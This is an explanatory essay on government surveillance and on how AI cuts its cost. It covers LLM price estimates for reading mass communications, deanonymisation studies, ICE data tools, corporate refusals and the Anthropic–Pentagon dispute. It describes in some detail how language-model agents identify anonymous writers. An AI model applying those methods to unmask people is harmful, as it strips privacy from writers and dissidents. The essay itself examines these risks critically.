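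Hacking takes little effort per person when many targets use the same service. In 2015 the FBI took over a child abuse website and, under a single warrant, sent software to more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries to identify its visitors. In 2020 French police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers. Investigators obtained about 115 million conversations from more than 60,000 users, and by 2023 police had made more than 6,500 arrests. Most users were probably criminals, but the police collected everyone's messages before identifying the users.

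Agencies that hack also have a reason not to report flaws that the manufacturer could fix. The NSA used one Windows flaw for years before it warned Microsoft in early 2017. By then someone had stolen its tools, and in May criminals or spies used them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. An official deciding whether to hack a phone compares the fee with the value of the messages, but the fee doesn't include the risk that the unfixed flaw poses to other people.

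### Going dark or a golden age?

The FBI has warned since about 2010 that it is "going dark", meaning that it has the legal authority to collect messages but increasingly lacks the technical ability. In 2011 the law professor Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad replied that governments were living in a "golden age for surveillance". They pointed to location data from phones, records of who contacts whom, and the many databases that businesses keep on their customers. Swire thought that any agency would prefer its modern position to the one it had in 1990, when it could tap most phones but had almost none of this data.

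The comparison is convincing for investigators as a whole. A detective in 1990 could not have learned where a suspect had been for the past four months, but police obtained that information about Timothy Carpenter. Agencies also buy phone locations without a warrant. Cameras, payment records and cloud accounts have multiplied since 2011, and encryption has affected few of them.

But one kind of information can't always replace another. Location data may show that two men met, but proving that they planned a murder may take a recording of their conversation. An investigator looking for someone who shares abuse images in private chats needs the images. The losses are concentrated in crimes that consist mainly of communication, and having more data about everybody else does little to help the victims of those crimes. Relying on other data can also lead police to collect more about innocent people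 than a wiretap on one suspect would have.

### Could software replace bulk collection?

After the 2013 disclosures, President Obama asked whether new software could let intelligence agencies replace bulk collection with targeted collection. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) that no software technique could fully replace bulk collection when an agency needs information about the past of someone it has only just identified.

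Suppose investigators learn a bomber's phone number today. Targeted collection can show whom the bomber contacts from now on, but software can't recover last month's contacts if nobody recorded them. Better targeting could narrow this gap by identifying suspects sooner, and phone companies or other businesses may have kept some of the records. The committee did not claim that access to past contacts was worth the cost or the intrusion, and the poor results of the NSA's phone-records program suggest that it often isn't.

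End-to-end encryption does little to reduce this kind of collection, because it leaves most records of who contacted whom visible. Agencies also have a reason to store encrypted messages. Under rules that Snowden disclosed, the NSA could keep encrypted communications longer than other material while it tried to break them. A future quantum computer might also decrypt messages that are unreadable today. Signal and Apple have started using encryption designed to resist such computers, but it can't protect messages that someone copied before the change.

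The committee thought controls on use were more promising than ending collection. An agency could keep bulk data in isolated systems, let software approve or refuse each search, and log every query for auditors. These controls would make misuse easier to detect, but a later government could loosen them.

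## Does AI make surveillance too cheap to give up?

Encryption makes some messages harder to read, but governments can still collect a lot of unencrypted text, along with location data and business records. Artificial intelligence (AI) is making all of this cheaper to analyse. If governments sometimes drop surveillance because it costs too much, a technology that cuts the cost a thousandfold might remove that reason.

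### The price of following someone

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what US federal agents would spend to follow a suspect's car in secret. It based its figures on *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which investigators had tracked a suspect for 28 days with a GPS device on his car. It priced an agent at $50 an hour, including benefits. Following a car in secret takes about five cars, so that one can follow whichever way the suspect turns. A GPS device takes four hours of agents' time to fit and remove, and has a service fee of about $40 a month.

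| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Bankston and Soltani argued that the expense of surveillance had protected people from it, an idea they took from the legal scholar Harry Surden. In 1980 the police could lawfully have followed almost anyone on public roads for a month, but they could afford to do so only in important cases. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned similarly in *Jones*. When technology removes the expense, people lose the protection even though no legislature has voted to end it.

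They proposed that courts make up for the loss by treating the use of a new technique as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which usually requires a warrant, if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. This rule fits the earlier cases fairly well. In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed police to follow a beeper on public roads, and a beeper cuts the cost of pursuit by only about 60 percent.

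Bankston and Soltani concede that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. Because they compare each technique with the previous generation, two successive fivefold cost cuts would never cross the line, even though together they make surveillance 25 times cheaper. Courts have not adopted the rule, but the reasoning behind it has had some influence. In *Carpenter*, the majority called phone tracking "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient" compared with older methods.

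### What it costs to read everything

Bankston and Soltani's estimates leave out the time agents spend studying the data. Studying a list of places may take little time, but studying messages used to be the main expense. Agencies have long collected more messages than their staff could read, so they searched for particular phone numbers or words, which finds only what the analyst thought to look for. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read every message and classify it by topic, whatever words the sender used.

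Suppose a government collects the messages of one million people who each send 50 a day. At five seconds a message, reading each day's 50 million messages takes about 69,000 hours, or about 8,700 people working eight-hour shifts every day. At $50 an hour, that costs about $3.5 million a day.

Companies price language models by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than an average word. If a message is 20 tokens long, each person sends 1,000 tokens a day. The estimate adds 500 tokens per person for instructions telling the model what to look for, and 20 for its answer, a score and a few words of explanation. In total, the model reads 1.5 billion tokens a day and writes 20 million. The table uses the prices in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, from autumn 2026.

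| Reader | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at $50 an hour | | $3.5 million | $1.3 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $16,000 | $5.8 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3,200 | $1.2 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $160 | $58,000 |

The cheapest model costs less per day than one human reader. At the same price, reading 50 messages a day from each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $20 million a year, a little less than the NSA spent each year on its narrower phone-records program. These figures exclude the cost of obtaining and storing the messages, and they assume the supplier allows this use. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost several times more. Even so, the saving far exceeds the tenfold threshold.

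Prices are also still falling. OpenAI released Luna in September 2026 at half the price of its predecessor or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*). *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by an average of 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, $0.0004. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year.

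The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Further price drops hardly matter for simple reading, since an agency that can afford staff can already afford Luna. They matter more for the strongest models, which are better at following coded language or a conversation that runs over months. A 13-fold drop would cut Astra's bill in the example from $5.8 million a year to about $450,000.

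Readers of Epoch AI's article raised two objections. The first was that investors are covering the losses of AI companies, so some of the fall in price may be a subsidy. The second was that reliable work costs more than a correct test answer, because it also requires repeated attempts, checking and a person to sign off the result. This objection is more serious for surveillance, where a wrong answer can put an innocent person under investigation.

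### False alarms

Cheap analysis also makes it easier to scan whole populations, where real targets are so rare that even accurate software flags mostly innocent people. If 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning attacks, software that is right 99 percent of the time finds 99 of them and wrongly flags about 100,000 others. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people alongside the 99, or about ten for each real target, which a police force could plausibly check by hand.

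The NSA has faced this problem with its SKYNET program, which used the phone metadata of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026). Slides from Snowden's documents, which The Intercept published in 2015, list false-alarm rates of 0.18 percent for one version and 0.008 percent for a better one. Both versions missed half of the real couriers. Across 55 million people, those rates would produce 99,000 and 4,400 wrong flags. One slide gave a top score to Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved meeting militants.

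If detectives spent ten hours on each of the 100,000 people the weaker software flags, the work would take a million hours and cost $50 million. No agency would pay that to find 99 real targets, so it would have to raise its threshold and flag fewer people. Now suppose an AI agent, a model that can search databases by itself, does a first check for $4 a person, or $400,000 for the whole list. If the agent clears 99 percent of the innocent people and keeps 99 percent of the real targets, about 1,000 innocent people and 98 targets remain.

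The second check will do that well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Checking the bureau chief's phone records again would flag him again, because he did call militants, but reading his news reports would clear him in seconds. AI follow-up therefore works best when it brings in new information, such as bank records, travel or what a person has written online. In this example, solving the detectives' problem this way would mean having software search the personal information of 100,000 innocent people.

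Officials could limit the harm by deleting the file of everyone who passes the check. But storage is cheap, and an agency that fears blame for missing an attacker has a reason to keep the files in case the check was wrong.

### Putting names to anonymous writers

Investigators could already identify some anonymous writers from details in their posts, but each one took hours, so only important targets were worth the effort. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could do this. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn pages with their real names. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names and links before giving the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67 percent, and named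 the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying 100,000 accounts would cost $100,000 to $400,000.

A second method searches a fixed set of accounts. One model extracts clues from each person's writing, such as jobs, places and interests. Software turns the clues into lists of numbers and finds the 100 accounts with the closest lists. A model then picks the best match or none, and a stronger model checks the pair and gives a confidence score. When the researchers set the confidence cutoff so that 99 percent of the accepted matches were correct, this method found 45 percent of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent.

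Earlier experiments had similar results. In 2025 Yuntao Du and colleagues reported that a team of four AI agents inferred personal details from anonymous accounts with 85 to 92 percent accuracy, though the researchers had to search LinkedIn by hand to test whether those details identified anyone. Another researcher, Li, used a language model to identify 6 of 24 scientists from interview transcripts with the names removed. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection, with 2 apparent mistakes.

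These tests probably overstate the danger to careful people. The Hacker News users had chosen to publish their real names, so they may have been less guarded in their posts than a dissident would be. People who write less are also harder to identify. When the researchers split film fans' Reddit posts into two profiles and tried to match them, they succeeded for 3 percent of those who mentioned one film in both profiles and 48 percent of those who mentioned ten or more.

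A government usually won't know whether the person it wants is in the collection at all, so false matches matter too. Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a true match, their method would find about 9 percent of the true matches, and nine in ten of the matches it reported would be correct. But this would require at most about one wrong match per million profiles without a true match, and they tested only 5,000 such profiles, too few to confirm a rate that low. If the method instead produced one wrong match per 2,000 profiles, a search through 10,000 profiles for one person would return about five wrong names and probably miss the right one.

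There is little public evidence that governments use these methods at scale. They cost so little that an agency could start using them without a budget request or new contract that outsiders might notice. Refusals by AI companies may not stop the agency, since each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

### Immigration enforcement

US immigration enforcement already combines databases on a large scale. ICE officers use Elite, an app made by the data-analysis company Palantir, to decide where to carry out raids. According to *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, Elite draws on health records, addresses and photos from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, which holds data on 79 million Americans. Officers also scan faces with a phone app, and a tool called Tangles monitors social media.

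Patients gave Medicaid their addresses to get health care, and the government reused them for policing. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, found the same reuse of administrative records when they compared six AI systems in countries as different as the Netherlands and China. Reusing data saves a government the cost of collecting it, which for text and addresses may now exceed the cost of analysis.

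ICE does not appear to have published error rates for these tools, and what little is known outside the agency comes from journalists, legislators and court cases. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that Elite gives each person's address a confidence score. The same month it reported that the face-recognition app had returned two different names for one woman whom officers had detained, though a single case is not enough to calculate an error rate. Matching records is also difficult. In 2025 ICE asked the Internal Revenue Service for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. Many of the others may never have filed a tax return.

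The harm from an error depends on whether anyone catches it. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treated a match from the face-recognition app as definitive, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate. This fits a pattern Sania and colleagues found across their cases, in which rules required a human check but users didn't do it properly.

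Budget pressure is unlikely to end this surveillance soon. In 2025 Congress gave ICE $75 billion, which it can spend until September 2029 without reporting requirements. Legal challenges have had more effect. In August 2025 a federal judge barred the government from giving ICE Medicaid data from the 20 states that had sued. At the end of the year the judge allowed it to share basic details such as addresses, but not medical records. Dismantling the system may be harder than limiting it. Staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, put sensitive Social Security data on unsecured cloud servers, and a later government can't delete copies it doesn't know about.

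### Does a low price prevent closure?

The claim that cheap surveillance will never end assumes that programs end because of their cost, which the earlier cases only partly support. Officials pay almost none of that cost themselves, so a drop from $100 million to $100,000 has little effect on their decision to keep a program. They do feel the burden on their staff, and AI reduces that burden. A language model could have ranked the DEA's unmanageable lists of buyers in an afternoon, and the agency might then have wanted to keep collecting bulk purchase records.

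Cheaper analysis doesn't remove the other reasons to give up surveillance. The NSA's narrower phone-records program had problems with unauthorised call records, which better software would not have made lawful. Flock's cameras, which use AI to identify cars, cost roughly $3,000 a year each. That is cheap by police standards, but more than 280 agencies dropped them or declined to renew, mostly for reasons other than expense.

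Amsterdam gave up an AI system at an even earlier stage. The city spent about €500,000 developing Smart Check, which scored welfare applications for possible fraud or error, and tried to remove bias from it. In a 2023 pilot the software was still biased, but against different groups, and it was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating. The city dropped it that November, according to a later investigation by Lighthouse Reports and *MIT Technology Review*. Smart Check would have cost little to keep running, but Amsterdam had tested it before caseworkers depended on it, and the official who cancelled it could point to the results.

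Cheap surveillance may also provoke more public opposition. A system that costs almost nothing per person tends to cover everyone, so its mistakes affect more people, as they did with China's health codes. In the 2022 survey, American liberals and conservatives approved of tracking people at unauthorised protests at almost the same rate, 43 and 40 percent, so opposition could come from both sides. But this agreement may not last. By late 2025, more than 40 percent of Democrats supported protesting without a permit against the other party, compared with under 20 percent of Republicans. A government that uses surveillance mainly on its opponents' protests might lose few of its own voters.

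Courts can make a cheap technique expensive again. After the *Jones* ruling, the FBI replaced GPS devices with teams of six to eight agents in many cases, according to a 2012 report that Bankston and Soltani cite. The ruling restored much of the expense that GPS had removed, although agents with a warrant could still use the devices. A court that required a warrant before software read a person's messages would have a similar effect. The software would still cost a fraction of a cent per person, but each warrant application would take hours.

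AI probably matters more after a surveillance program closes than before. An agency that had dismissed thousands of readers would once have needed years to replace them, as American codebreakers did after 1929. An agency that relies on a language model can resume within days if it still has the data. ICE stopped buying phone locations in 2023 and was buying them again in 2025, without rebuilding anything. AI also makes old archives more useful. At Luna's price, rereading five years of messages from the million people in the example would cost about $290,000. Deleting the data therefore matters more when closing a program than it did when nobody had time to read it.

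### Cheaper oversight

The same fall in price could help the people who supervise surveillance. Outside agencies made 1.6 million searches, according to Pflugerville's police data. An auditor who spent a minute on each would need about 13 years of full-time work. If each log entry is 200 tokens long and the model writes a 30-token assessment, Luna could review them all for about $56 and Astra for $5,600. Either model could flag officers who searched for the same car every night, or whose stated reason didn't match any case number.

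A false alarm also does less harm here than in a search for terrorists, because a wrongly flagged officer only has to explain a search. But a model can check only what is in the log. DEA investigators typically gave one sentence of justification for each target, and officers who know what the software flags can learn to write justifications that pass.

Few officials gain anything by discovering misuse in their own agency, so expense has not been the only obstacle to audits. Supervisors at the Department of Homeland Security, for example, never reviewed their staff's searches of phone location data. Even cheap audits will therefore probably happen mainly where a law requires them or where outsiders can obtain the logs, as a resident did in Pflugerville.

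AI could also make searches narrower. Software could search stored messages and show an analyst only those that concern a particular plot, with other people's names hidden, as the Total Information Awareness researchers had planned. But the software would still read every message, and the European Court of Human Rights treats even that as an intrusion, though a lesser one.

Outsiders can use AI to find out what governments aren't telling them. US agencies must publish lists of how they use AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and auditors have found other agencies' lists incomplete. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran software that detects AI-written text on about 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. The software found almost no AI writing in documents from 2021, but by 2026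 four of the ten sources, including China's internet regulator, showed clear signs of it. Journalists could repeat the test every month without officials' cooperation.

The method is far from detecting surveillance, because it detects how an agency drafts its documents, not how it analyses data about the public. Such software also makes mistakes, and people can evade it by rewording the text. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest using the results to decide where to look more closely, for instance in an agency's purchasing records. Those records are more likely to be informative about surveillance, because an agency that pays a company to read messages has to sign a contract with it, and contracts have exposed programs before.

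## Can companies stop surveillance by refusing to supply it?

An agency that wants software to read messages usually has to buy it from a company. Private firms also run the phone networks, store the data and make the cameras, so surveillance depends on their cooperation. American companies have refused to help several times since 2001, which has delayed and embarrassed governments, but the agencies have usually found another supplier.

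### Qwest

After the September 11 attacks, the NSA asked large American phone companies for their customers' call records without a court order. Qwest, which served 14 western and midwestern states, refused. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, concluded that handing over the records would break federal privacy law, according to a 2006 statement by his lawyer. The lawyer said the government had shown no wish to use any legal process, not even the secret surveillance court.

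Qwest's refusal probably deprived the NSA of few call records. According to a draft report by the agency's inspector general, which Snowden disclosed, the NSA could reach about 81 percent of international calls through just three cooperating companies. One company also can't hide most of its customers' calls, because the other person often uses a different company, which may also have a record. If the refusing company has a tenth of all customers and people call each other at random, 19 out of 100 calls involve at least one of its customers, but only one is between two of them. People mostly call others nearby, so a regional company like Qwest could protect many more local calls than this, but the NSA was looking for links to terrorists abroad.

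Nacchio later said, while defending himself against insider trading charges, that the NSA had punished Qwest by withdrawing secret contracts. He wanted to show that he had expected those contracts when he sold his shares. The judge kept the classified evidence out of the trial, and a jury convicted him in 2007. Nobody outside the government has established whether the NSA retaliated.

### Immunity for the companies that helped

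After the press exposed the program, customers filed about forty lawsuits against the companies that had cooperated. Federal law sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each customer whose records a company knowingly and unlawfully discloses, so a company with 50 million customers could in theory have owed $50 billion.

In July 2008 Congress removed that risk, in the same law that created Section 702. A judge now had to dismiss a lawsuit if the Attorney General certified that the company had acted on a written assurance that the program was lawful and authorised by the President. The Senate voted 66 to 32 against an amendment to remove this immunity. A federal judge dismissed the main group of lawsuits in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to revive them in 2012.

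Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had relied on the President's word in an emergency, and that punishing them would make other companies hesitate in the next one. That is a fair reason to blame the companies less, but the threat of a lawsuit was the main financial reason for a company to ask whether a request was legal. Qwest, which had refused, gained nothing from the law, and the next company to receive a request would know that Congress might forgive it for complying.

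### The facial-recognition pauses of 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies changed their policies within four days. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until Congress regulated it.

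Congress never passed a law regulating police use of facial recognition. Amazon extended its pause on police use of its Rekognition software indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from doing facial recognition with the OpenAI models it sells. IBM, however, won a £54.7 million contract in 2023 for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching. The US Justice Department disclosed in early 2024 that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition. Amazon said this did not breach its pause, which covered a narrower use.

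The pauses did little to stop police from using facial recognition, because police mostly bought it from specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia. Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon. The pauses also cost the three companies very little, which may be why two have lasted.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

The 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon was a harder test, because the military already relied on the company's product. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

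The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms on which the military could use Claude. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

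On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Relations worsened after the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that month. Anthropic asked Palantir, which supplies the military with software that used Claude, whether Claude had played a part. Anthropic described the question as routine. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the question made him worry that a refusal by the software could put troops at risk in the next operation.

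On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

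### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's main argument is that the law, not a vendor, should decide what the military may do. Unlike company executives, officials answer to Congress, the courts and voters. Hegseth told Amodei that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to a limit, which would be hard to do in combat. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that this was illegal.

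Amodei told Michael that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Agencies can buy Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant, and a language model can combine those scattered records into a profile of almost anyone, across the whole population. Most people would call such a program mass surveillance, but government lawyers could call it a lawful use. Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

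If mass surveillance was already illegal, Anthropic's exception should not have restricted the Pentagon any further. Officials could reply that they objected to the company interpreting the exception, since no statute defines "mass surveillance" and a cautious supplier might apply the term to ordinary intelligence work. But in an internal memo that The Information published in March, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. This is one side's account, and Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone. If his account is accurate, the two sides disagreed about a particular kind of surveillance as well as about who should interpret the exception.

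### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth relied on two different laws to designate Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

| | Defence purchasing law of 2010 | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the designation | 8 April: the judges left the designation in force |
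| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | The government's appeal against the March ruling is on hold | On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or insert unwanted functions into it. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do this. The company cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to agreeing on a contract. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. She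 added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the government's judgment. When it refused in April to suspend the other designation, it weighed a contained financial loss to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. In September the majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according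 to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority's concern is a reasonable ground for changing suppliers. A commander might sensibly avoid software whose maker objects to some of its uses, however honest the maker is. It is a weaker ground for the designation, which also bars Anthropic from other companies' Pentagon contracts. Frazier (2026) criticises the court in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

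Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over all contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November 2026, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in California has to wait for the outcome (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

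### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. The contract language it published allows use for all lawful purposes, lists laws the military must follow, and rules out unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. Critics replied that the listed laws already let agencies buy data. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause barring the military from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. The NSA and other defence intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use the models.

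On paper, this clause covers the practice that worried Amodei, so OpenAI may have won through negotiation much of what Anthropic was refused. The public argument over Anthropic probably helped OpenAI. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out Americans whose data is collected along with a foreign target's. The clause also refers to existing law, so government lawyers could read it as forbidding only what is already illegal.

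Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in his memo. OpenAI told critics that its models would run on its own cloud systems, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff. If that arrangement lasts, OpenAI may be better able than Anthropic was to notice a breach, though outsiders cannot check whether it has noticed any.

Other companies accepted similar or looser terms. Elon Musk's xAI agreed in February to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. In April, according to The Information, Google signed a classified agreement that included wording against domestic mass surveillance but gave the company no right to veto lawful operations. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

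### When a refusal works

A company's refusal has the most effect when the buyer has no other supplier. The Pentagon was briefly close to that position. Jeans and Stone reported in March that its Maven system, which Palantir supplies for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that any replacement also had to pass strict security reviews before it could run on a classified system.

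The military still managed the change without a gap in service. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and by 10 September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that the department now wanted several.

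A company's refusal is much less likely to stop a government that has several possible suppliers. If each company has a 70 percent chance of refusing a particular request, a government with one possible supplier will be refused 70 percent of the time. With four suppliers who decide independently, all four will refuse only 24 percent of the time. One company's refusal can also make others more or less likely to refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers had seen what the government did to a company that refused.

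A refusal also fails if a different product does the same job. In 2016 Apple fought a court order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI dropped the case after paying an outside firm to break in. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud services to Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit had moved the recordings out within days of the report, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

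Whether courts protect a company that refuses affects how many others will try. A company that refuses risks losing the government as a customer under Lin's ruling, and can also lose work with the government's contractors under the D.C. Circuit's. Anthropic told the court that the cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, compared with at most $100 million a year from its Pentagon agreement. The final cost may be lower. According to WileyConnect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. But a company's lawyers have to plan for the larger figure. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the decision leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as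 a risk.

Even if Anthropic won both cases outright, that would not stop the Pentagon from using AI to analyse Americans' data. The cases concern how the government may treat Anthropic, and neither limits what officials may do with another company's model.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make refusal even less effective, because the developer can't withdraw them or see what users do with them. Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the army, built a military intelligence tool on one of Meta's Llama models even though its licence banned military use, and Meta could only object. Closed models such as Claude give their makers a little more control, because customers have to come back for the next version, but a military customer could in principle keep running a copy it already has.

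This matters more for surveillance than for many other uses, because sorting messages or matching names to addresses doesn't need the best model. If no leading company would serve an agency, the agency could still do much of this work with free software on its own computers. But it would need the data, so refusals by companies that hold phone, location or account records may now be harder to get around than refusals by companies that make the models.

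### Putting the limits into law

Both sides of the Anthropic dispute can support legislation in principle. The Pentagon says the law should set the limits, and Amodei complains that the law is out of date. In March 2026, a few weeks after the designation, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who once worked for the CIA, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and restrict autonomous weapons and AI's role in launching nuclear weapons.

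A law like this would bind the user of the software and not just the seller, so it would apply no matter which company supplied the model, and even if the agency had downloaded it for free. It would cover the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, but not the FBI or ICE, which also buy Americans' data.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Ron Wyden and the Republican senator Mike Lee introduced the same month with allies in the House, would restrict access to the data instead. It would stop federal agencies from buying Americans' records from brokers when they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get them, and would require a warrant for most searches of Section 702 data for Americans' messages. It would address Amodei's main example more fully than Slotkin's bill, because an agency cannot analyse records it has not obtained. Neither bill has become law.
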